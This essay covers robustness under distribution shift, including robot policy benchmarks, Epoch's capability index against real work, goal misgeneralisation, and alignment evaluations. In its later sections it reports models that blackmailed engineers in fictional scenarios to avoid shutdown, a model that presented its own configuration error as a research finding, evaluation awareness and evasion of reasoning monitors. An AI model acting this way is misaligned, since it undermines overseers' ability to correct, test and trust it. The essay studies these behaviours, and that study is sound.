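*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that some policies carried out the usual grasping movement even after researchers removed the object from these tasks. They moved in nearly the same way when the instruction consisted of meaningless symbols. This resembles memorisation, but according to the paper, these observations don't establish the cause.

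The researchers then tested 17 policies on eight tasks with 22 changes made before the robot started and 20 made while it was moving. The table gives the success rates of six policies:

| Policy | Ordinary tasks | Changes before the start | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
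| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

The first four policies differ by at most 1.4 points on ordinary tasks but by up to 17 points after a change. When the change came before the task started, π0 had the smallest drop of all 17 policies, at 25.1 points, but it still failed most of the changed tasks.

Rewording the instruction only slightly lowered most policies' success rates. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, still succeeded 94.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the policies don't always follow their instructions, and a robot that ignores an instruction will perform the same however it is worded. A better test would also include instructions that should change what the robot does.

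Some combinations of changes were far worse than either change alone, as the next table shows for one pair. If every case that failed under the pair also failed under at least one of the two changes alone, the pair's success rate would be at least the sum of the two separate rates minus 100%.

| Policy | First change | Second change | Lowest rate without interaction | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
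| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 63.8% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 72.5% | 86.7% | 59.2% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 80.3% | 91.2% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 86.7% | 12.9% |

The rates are so far below this minimum that the two changes must interact. A standard that tested one change at a time, with a 30-point tolerance, would approve all five policies and miss the problem. However, the results are close to 12.5%, or one task in eight, so five different policies may have succeeded at the same single task. If so, the combination may have made the other seven unusually hard.

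Training on altered tasks helped, but unevenly. The researchers retrained π0.5 on ten demonstrations of each of eight training tasks, then tested it on other tasks with the same five kinds of change. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of that gain came from tasks with obstacles in the robot's path, where the rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. On the other four kinds of change, it rose by about 9 percentage points on average, and π0.5 still succeeded only 20.8% of the time with a shifted camera.

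Training on one set of changes did not necessarily help with another. When the change was made before the task began, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on an earlier robustness benchmark succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a similar version trained only on ordinary tasks.

### From benchmarks to real work

These experiments change one feature of a task at a time, but a job differs from a benchmark in many features. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a benchmark index and a test based on its own employees' work.

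An index of this kind combines many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope α for each benchmark. A model's expected score is then an S-shaped function of

α(*C* − *D*)

A single *C* for each model works well if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything, but it hides their different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Their gap on the overall index is also small compared with how much the index moves. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 166.

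Epoch gave six models 11 real work tasks, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that it could hand over 65% of the work.

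The failures were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models it was studying. A benchmark that only tested whether the code worked might have given it full marks.

In November, Epoch tested the next versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

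A gap of 17 points is large, but the number of tasks is small. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the margin of error would be about 13 points. The gap would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain. The tasks also come from one employer, and another company might find the opposite. The index may still be right about the benchmarks it summarises, but the result shows that applying it to a particular job is an extrapolation that needs its own evidence.

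### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

Every test so far measured how well a system did its task. Sometimes it matters more whether the system is still pursuing the right goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this in agents that learned from rewards, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

One agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent was still good at avoiding obstacles and monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

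In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent after a shift but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. An agent that fell into the first pit after the shift would instead have lost its skill. Whether the CoinRun agent counts as robust depends on which ability is measured, since after the shift it could still reach the end of a level but lost the ability to collect the coin.

The cause is the same as with the marker at hospital A, but more extreme. During training, running to the end and collecting the coin earned the same reward, so the rewards could not determine which one the agent learned. Placing the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it, which is an easy fix for someone who already suspects that the agent has learned the wrong goal.

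In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it needed.

The CoinRun agent may never have had a goal, just a habit of running to the right. The experiment with the moved coin cannot distinguish the two, although a level that ended on the left might. The practical problem for a developer is the same either way, because the agent's skill makes the failure harder to notice. A robot that efficiently does the wrong thing is therefore more likely to leave the laboratory than one that drops everything.

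### Does alignment training carry over?

Developers of language models also want certain behaviour to persist when circumstances change. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, for example by being honest and not harming people, but the model will later encounter situations that its training did not include.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, followed up an earlier Anthropic study in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas. Some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training such behaviour out of older versions of Anthropic's model, Claude:

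| Training material | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases like those in the test | Better scores on the test, but not in separate audits |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | Misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero |
| Documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude | Also helped |
| Stories in which AIs behave well | Also helped |

Training on cases like the test, the obvious method, may have taught the model only how to respond to that kind of story, much as rule M learned the marker. A developer who looked only at the test score would have missed this possibility. The improvement from the advice training is more impressive because it had to carry over to a different kind of situation. In training, the model advised a person who had a dilemma, while in the test the model had the dilemma itself.

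Still, a rate near zero on one fictional test is limited evidence about conduct in general. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if methods like the advice training are better than usual but still don't work in every situation. Lindsey's remark is a broad judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but it is more recent.

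The difference between a model and the whole system also matters for conduct. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, and reported fewer bad outcomes than for any other leading model it tested. To make the comparison fair, it left out its products' usual protections, such as automatic review and requests for confirmation. The system did better still with its default protections. The first result is more useful to companies building their own products on the model, and the second to people using OpenAI's products.

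### When a model recognises the test

If a model recognises these tests and behaves differently as a result, adding more tests that it recognises will not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the situations it takes for tests and 2% of those it takes for real. It recognises 90% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests. The developer will measure

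0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

but the rate in real use will be

0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.81%

which is about six times as high. If the model behaved the same way in both kinds of situation, recognising the test would do no harm.

Developers now look for signs that a model knows it is being evaluated, and include the results in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reported more of these signs than before. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI also reported fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This drop may mean that the model behaves better or that it is better at recognising simulations, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

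Signs that a model recognises a test don't prove that this recognition changes its behaviour. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping everything else the same. Anthropic tried this for its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent being tested. In some scenarios, the model then misbehaved more often. The method depends on having found the right patterns, and suppressing them may affect other behaviour, but it tests robustness more directly than counting how often a model mentions being evaluated.

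Counting mentions can also miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. The same OpenAI card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If that ability carries over to ordinary use, developers can rely less on the written reasoning to reveal what the model has noticed.

Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real requests, but a more capable model may detect smaller mistakes in the imitation. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in actual use, which avoids the need for imitation. This works best for common behaviour, such as whether a model reports that it couldn't find a file. Opportunities for the most serious kinds of misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer, are rare in ordinary work, so developers still depend mainly on invented scenarios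 to test for them.
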